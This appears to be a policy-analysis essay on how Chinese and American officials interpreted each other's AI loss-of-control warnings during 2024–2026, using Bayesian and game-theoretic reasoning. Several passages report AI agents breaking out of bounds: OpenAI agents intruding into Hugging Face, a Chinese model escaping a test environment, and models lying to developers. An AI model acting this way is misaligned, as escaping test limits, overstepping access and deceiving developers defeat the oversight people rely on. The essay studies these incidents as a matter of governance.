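Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, without enforcement or verification, meant to make rivals more transparent to each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University sees the channel's limited demands as an advantage, telling Lim and Kok that both sides need only recognise shared vulnerabilities and do not need strategic trust first.

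He has a point about emergencies. An alert about an incident that has hit an outside victim is easy to confirm, and a state that sent several accurate ones would build a track record. But a rival can't confirm an alert about an incident entirely inside a laboratory, so that alert would be cheap talk, and it would also reveal the sender's capabilities. The channel will probably carry more alerts about outside incidents than about laboratory ones, though the laboratory ones would reveal the most about loss of control.

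Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

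## How China and the United States have received each other's warnings

When Washington and Beijing announced their AI dialogue in September 2026, Chinese regulators had been writing about loss of control for two years. American warnings therefore had to raise an existing estimate of the risk rather than introduce the idea. Hardly anyone outside the Chinese leadership knows how high that estimate was. Outsiders rely on policy texts, newspapers and a few surveys, which show what people were willing to say publicly and are only moderate evidence of what leaders believe.

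### What each side believed by 2025

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces China's official language on this risk to a safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI would gather resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In the expanded version of September 2025, they added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence could come before these steps, and they introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later described the principle as a guard against risks to human survival.

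A drafter who can't rule something out may think it has a 1 percent chance or a 20 percent chance. But the wording shows that the drafters didn't put the chance at zero, so evidence could still move them.

The Trump administration was less explicit. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House conceded that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, and recommended research on controlling them, mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The loud American warnings came from scientists and companies, so the American state had hardly acted as a sender in the theory's sense. Chinese readers had to decide how much they could infer from a private company's warning beyond facts about the company itself.

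Opinion surveys from these years measured more general attitudes toward AI than belief about loss of control. In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese respondents answered online and were more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole. Someone can like AI products and still fear that a much stronger system would escape control.

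Expert surveys come closer, but their results depend on the wording of the questions. In the late-2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers behind the figures in the first section, different groups got slightly different questions. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and its median answer was 5 percent. Another group estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and its median was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. If mentioning control can double the median answer, a rival's estimate moving from 0.10 to 0.15 would be hard to detect with a survey like this. No published survey seems to have put the same question about loss of control to officials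 in both countries, let alone before and after a warning.

### Mythos as a weapon

Anthropic released Claude Mythos in April 2026. Zhang Xiaoru (2026), in *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* ("The world urgently needs to improve AI governance faster"), told readers of the state news agency Xinhua that the model could find many undiscovered flaws in mainstream software and develop ways to exploit them, and that people in finance and technology were worried. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Mythos and a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might endanger the information systems China depends on most.

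Both accepted that the model was powerful and did not dismiss the American claims as marketing. But they saw it as a danger from America, which is not the belief a worried sender would want to spread. A minister who thinks Mythos could break into Chinese networks has a reason to want a Chinese equivalent. That September, Zhou Li (2026) was already boasting in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance") that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had scored higher than Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about cyberattacks.

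Anthropic also made it easy for Chinese officials to see a motive behind its warnings about AI risk. On 14 May, a month after the release, it published a policy paper advising Washington to take tougher measures to slow China's AI development. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper ill-timed because the newspaper thought Anthropic should have been advocating dialogue at that point.

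### The Hugging Face intrusion as proof, and as an American fault

The intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July drew a different response. Three days after OpenAI admitted its part, Zhong Yan (2026) published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Zhong first wrote that what people had long worried about had finally happened. He compared the agents to a student who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. He then retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the whole planet into paper clips because nobody gave it any other goal.

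Zhong's evidence for the wider danger was almost entirely Western. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who told a conference in Shanghai in 2025 that the chance of a complete loss of control was between 10 and 20 percent. He also cited Elon Musk in support of Hinton's view and the AI scientist Yann LeCun against it, and concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk and not as science fiction. The older warnings had evidently reached him, and the intrusion in July gave him an event to cite as well as opinions.

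He then blamed the event on American governance. He argued that the United States lets the market lead and pays little attention to safety, which makes it very likely that AI will go badly wrong, and he cited the intrusion as an example. He thought the European Union erred the other way, with regulation too strict for innovation. He proposed speeding up governance while continuing to develop and use AI.

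This reading lets a government accept the incident without becoming much more afraid of its own programme. Suppose a Chinese official concludes that there is a 30 percent chance that American developers will lose control of an advanced system, but thinks Chinese supervision would stop four out of five such failures. He puts the risk from a Chinese system at 6 percent, far below the 30 percent at which the receiver in the running example slows down. He may well worry about accidents in California and press Washington to prevent them, but see no reason for Chinese companies to slow down.

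Other Chinese commentators drew a commercial lesson. Hugging Face had analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*, Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) quoted experts who took this as support for China's policy of open, shared AI. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, published in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, Wei (2026) argued that closed models aren't inherently safer and that governments need to cooperate. These are fair points about defending a network, but an open model that turned out to be dangerous could not be recalled, which is an argument against China's policy for someone who fears loss of control.

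### The extinction warnings of September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he thought neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Smith (2026) reproduces both posts in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Coxon's post had 170 million views within a week.

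Chinese state media first reported the warnings quite plainly. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a *Global Times* item that another state newspaper's website carried on 10 September. The item relayed an American news report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade, with the caveat that they saw no imminent threat.

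The same day, Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm") took a related American warning very seriously. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align advanced AI, and had called on the industry to slow down voluntarily until it had common safety standards. Guancha, a Shanghai news site, explained his argument at length and closed by telling readers that little time was left. It also found it ironic that Pachocki then insisted OpenAI must keep building stronger models so that defenders would have them before attackers did. Guancha compared this to the nuclear arms race, in which each side uses the need for defence to justify going faster.

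Pachocki's essay and Anthropic's warnings are about the same danger, but the Chinese press was hardest on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown and for measures to preserve the American lead. On 17 September ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) summarised a *Global Times* article in which Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI institute in Shenzhen, suggested that Amodei wanted restrictions on Chinese companies because their open models compete with Anthropic's. The article also quoted American critics. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei wanted to consolidate control over AI, and *The Atlantic* had described Amodei's argument as a way to keep the market by spreading fear. Because Americans also questioned Amodei's sincerity, Chinese editors could quote them to discount his warning.

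*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes the reaction among Chinese technologists, who read American AI papers and know the people who write them. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to give everyone access to the best AI. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced systems to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Chinese media, including the state-owned financial outlet *Yicai*, covered the post sympathetically, and commenters called Amodei's talk of major AI risks alarmist. Liu feared a world in which a few companies own the strongest AI and everyone else has only weak versions. Someone with that fear has reason to speed up when an American company asks for a pause.

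Zhang thinks many Chinese readers misjudge how sincere the Americans are. She writes that political analysts in Beijing explain what American executives do by looking at balance sheets and polls, and miss the executives' convictions. That summer she told a well-read Chinese acquaintance about Amodei's reasoning that democracies must lead in AI because AI brings national power, and he asked whether there was really nothing more to it. Her evidence is mostly posts and comments on Chinese platforms, where censors limit what people can write and angry readers comment more than indifferent ones. It is much better evidence of how a vocal group of engineers reacted than of how ministers did.

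Coxon's warning should have been more convincing than Amodei's, because he gave up his job and accused his own employer, which he would hardly have done for a marketing campaign. But a receiver who believes he is sincere still has to ask how often sincere insiders would be this afraid if the danger were manageable. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 90 percent chance of such warnings if the danger is real and a 60 percent chance if it isn't, because the laboratories recruit people who already believe in it. The warnings would then raise his estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

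Smith concluded from these events, in the subtitle of his essay, that "we need to make CHINA properly scared", which could summarize the sender's strategy. Chinese readers can see this too, and a rival that reads of a plan to frighten it will give the next unproven warning less weight, though this would not hurt a sender with a test whose results it can't falsify.

### Why the warnings seemed remote

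Distrust only partly explains Chinese scepticism about AI warnings. Lily Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* article carried by The Straits Times, reports that doomsday warnings feel distant and distinctly Western to many people in China. Kuo writes that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible.

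An official who thinks this way can agree that AI agents will misbehave, even badly, and still put the danger in the "manageable" column of the running example, because he expects the state to contain it. More incidents like those in July won't change his view much, since people stopped the agents every time. He would need evidence of a system that a government couldn't stop even with full power over its networks and data centres. A test of whether copies of an AI survive a simulated national shutdown would address his belief much more directly than another test of whether a model lies to its developers.

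The two countries also interpret new evidence differently. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, says that Americans read every incident and every solved mathematics problem as a sign of whether artificial general intelligence is close. Chinese political leaders, he says, assess new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". Thompson also quotes the researcher Zilan Qian, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often picture software improving itself suddenly. Both sides could therefore accept the same test result but disagree about what it implies. Alonso and Câmara's model excludes this possibility by assuming that both sides agree on a test's error rates.

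Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy at Carnegie, finds a further obstacle in Beijing's distrust of deals with a stronger party. The weaker side can expect the stronger one to write the terms and keep its lead under them, and it may doubt that it could enforce the deal. Kosygin faced a similar offer at Glassboro. On this account, a Chinese leader could believe the American warning completely and still refuse the pause proposed with it.

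### The *Qiushi* essay

Two months after the sceptical reception of the Anthropic warnings, *Qiushi* itself printed much stronger language. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote on 16 November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even pose a major risk to human survival.

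*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The comparison with the 2024 framework supports him, because its drafters had only declined to rule out what future systems might do, whereas Qing wrote about signs in existing systems. On 27 November, Qiushi's website reran the first part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), including the sentence on human survival but not the later complaints about other countries.

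The more cautious reading is that the journal was expressing its own view and that policy hasn't changed. Jacquesthibs notes that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown, and that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. Much of the rest of the essay supports this reading. The passage on survival comes at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. He blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs that have worn down trust between the great powers and held up work such as joint risk assessment. He recommends that cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. If Chinese leaders now saw losing control of AI as a pressing danger,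 they would probably put it nearer the front of the list.

Chinese companies haven't slowed down either. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu is aiming for a "fully self-training" model next, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improving AI a very plain idea. These companies are working towards AI that improves itself, which Qing associates with danger.

Suppose an American official had put the chance that Chinese leaders would join a pause at 20 percent before reading the essay. If they would, she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that *Qiushi* would print it. If they wouldn't, she puts that chance at 30 percent, since editors may act on their own or want to please foreign readers before a summit. The essay then raises her estimate to 33 percent. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states that each rate a catastrophe as three times as bad as a safe win is good must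 each be 48 percent sure that the other would join a pause, so she would keep racing. If both rated it six times as bad, 13 percent would be enough, and she could have paused without reading the essay. The essay can therefore change her decision only if her worry about catastrophe already falls within a certain range.

### How Americans read Chinese statements

Americans often discuss Chinese safety policy without consulting any Chinese text. Thompson reports hearing from people in the AI industry that America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but can't do so unless China does, and that China won't. The host of Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Nathan Goes to China* calls this the "but China" endpoint and estimates that about half of American arguments over AI policy end there. He spent two weeks in China in July 2026, attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing,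 and devoted a long episode to rebutting the claim that China doesn't care about AI safety.

Translation adds to the confusion. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July that AI should "always remain under human control", in what Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* describes as his most extensive statement on AI so far. The Chinese word *anquan*, which the guests also discuss, covers both safety and security. An American can take a promise of *anquan* to be about machines escaping control or information escaping the Party's control, and Chinese officials often mean both.

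Specialists disagree about what Chinese developers want, too. Several long insisted that Chinese laboratories weren't seriously trying to build artificial general intelligence. Thompson reports that they became less certain after the leak of a transcript from a closed investor meeting in May 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed himself to that goal. Liang hadn't chosen to tell Americans this, so they had less reason to discount it than they would a public speech. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics adds that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, expecting American companies to do the hard work on alignment and security and planning to use the results.

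The best case against AI arms control holds even if Chinese leaders are sincere. Satellites can count missile silos, but a forbidden training run looks much like other work in a data centre, and engineers can carry the resulting model out on a drive. Opponents also doubt that Beijing would keep its word. In 2015 Xi agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. And since the United States leads, it would give up more by stopping. To someone who accepts these points, even a heartfelt Chinese statement about human survival changes little, because a frightened government might still cheat if it thought its own engineers were more careful than the other side's.

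One weakness of the argument is that it treats verification as something a deal either has or lacks. Katzke and Futerman have shown that the more a state fears a race, the less confidence it needs in its rival's compliance, so American officials would have reason to accept a less perfect check if they became more worried. But many of them seem to fear China more than they fear AI. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes that everything is over if America loses AI to China, because a Chinese superintelligence could disable American cyber and nuclear forces. Sheehan grants that the two countries are in a real prisoner's dilemma but doubts that a superintelligence could disable those forces, a claim he says nuclear experts find hard to accept.

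The doubt greatly affects American willingness to pause. Suppose the sender in the running example thinks that slowing down would bring an even chance of Chinese dominance, and that dominance would be as bad as a loss of control. Slowing down is then worth −3.5 to him instead of 0, and he prefers racing until he puts the danger at 0.65 instead of 0.30. Chinese safety statements can't raise his estimate that far. Evidence that a lead in AI would not disable nuclear forces might do more to make him willing to slow down, and it would have to come mostly from American experts.

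Americans can judge China's concern by some of its actions as well as its words. In May China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" among the risks and require developers of AI agents to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The guidelines burden Chinese companies but not American ones, so they are better evidence of concern than a speech to foreign delegates. The burden is small, though, as China's standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, and Beijing hasn't proposed the independent monitors inside companies that Anthropic has advocated.

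Chinese readers can apply the same standard to Washington. In September, while Anthropic's researchers were warning of extinction, Trump dismissed the doomsday talk to protect the American lead. A Chinese official could conclude from this that the American government did not believe the warnings.

### What caused the change in language

Between 2024 and late 2026, Chinese official writing on loss of control over AI became more definite and appeared in more authoritative documents. American warnings, the summer's incidents and China's own progress could each explain this, and the order of events is not enough to separate these explanations.

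| Date | Event | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | | Framework does not rule out future AI competing for control |
| September 2025 | | New version adds a sudden leap in intelligence |
| April–May 2026 | Anthropic releases Mythos and asks Washington to slow China | Guidelines on AI agents |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had reported an intrusion a day earlier | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control |
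| 24 July | OpenAI had admitted its part three days earlier | *Qiushi*'s website treats the intrusion as proof |
| August | A Chinese model gets out of a British test environment | |
| September | Extinction warnings from Anthropic staff | State media report them, then attack Amodei |
| 16 November | Xi meets Trump three days later | *Qiushi* essay |

The regulators' texts date from 2024 and 2025, so the events of 2026 can't have caused the concern. Western warnings from earlier years probably contributed to it. The 2024 framework's list, which describes an AI that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power, is close to the one Western safety researchers had been using. Xi spoke four days before OpenAI's admission, so the intrusion is very unlikely to have prompted his words.

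The incidents better explain what changed afterwards. Zhong based his commentary on one of them, and a year earlier there would have been much less evidence for Qing's claim that models "already" show signs of escape. But *Qiushi* might have published the essay anyway, to support Xi's call for global governance or to set the tone for his meeting with Trump.

The September warnings are close to a natural experiment because they came without a new incident. The immediate reaction was coverage, followed by suspicion. If warnings alone could change Chinese opinion quickly, the change should have shown then. They may still have slowly influenced people other than *Global Times* writers, and the *Qiushi* essay two months later is consistent with that.

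China's own progress could have made Beijing more willing to discuss limits on AI in two ways. First, Chinese engineers who build stronger agents see misbehaviour for themselves, so they do not have to trust American warnings. In August the UK AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had got past the limits of its testing environment. Second, China may be catching up with the United States. Zhou wrote in September that Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison, and that the gap between Chinese and American AI kept narrowing. If Zhao is right about deals with a stronger party, a narrower gap makes Beijing more willing to discuss limits even if its estimate of the danger stays the same. It is similarly unclear whether Moscow agreed to the ABM Treaty because it had changed its mind or only because it had caught up.

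Looking for a single cause may be a mistake. Suppose a Chinese official starts with a 0.10 probability that the danger is real and treats the pieces of evidence as independent. The American warnings are 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and the July intrusion is about 1.6 times as likely, as in the earlier calculations. An escape by a Chinese model in a Chinese laboratory would be twice as likely. Any one of these leaves him below 0.19, and any two leave him at 0.26 or lower. All three bring him to 0.35, and he slows down. If the Chinese escape came last, he would probably say that it had convinced him, and a historian might conclude that the American warnings had failed, even though he would not have slowed down without them.

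Better evidence could partly separate the explanations. Drafts and internal instructions would show when *Qiushi*'s editors commissioned the essay and what they had been reading, but those may stay secret for decades. The examples officials choose are easier to observe. Chinese texts that dwell on escapes by Chinese models would point to experience at home, and texts that keep citing OpenAI would point to the American incidents, but the essay doesn't name any model. If firsthand evidence matters most, concern within China should also rise first among the people who test Kimi and GLM, and only later in ministries that rely on the press.

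A survey experiment could test the warnings. Researchers could describe the same escape to several hundred Chinese AI engineers, attribute it at random to an American company, a Chinese one or the British institute, and ask them to estimate the probability of losing control before and after reading the description. They would need to ask separately whether China should slow down, since an engineer may raise his estimate and still want to race, or keep his estimate and welcome a deal between equals. The questions would have to stay the same each year. Even then, the survey would cover only engineers, while the decision belongs to the Party leadership. The leadership's beliefs will show mainly in whether it accepts limits that burden Chinese companies, such as a ban on releasing the weights of models that fail a test for escape.
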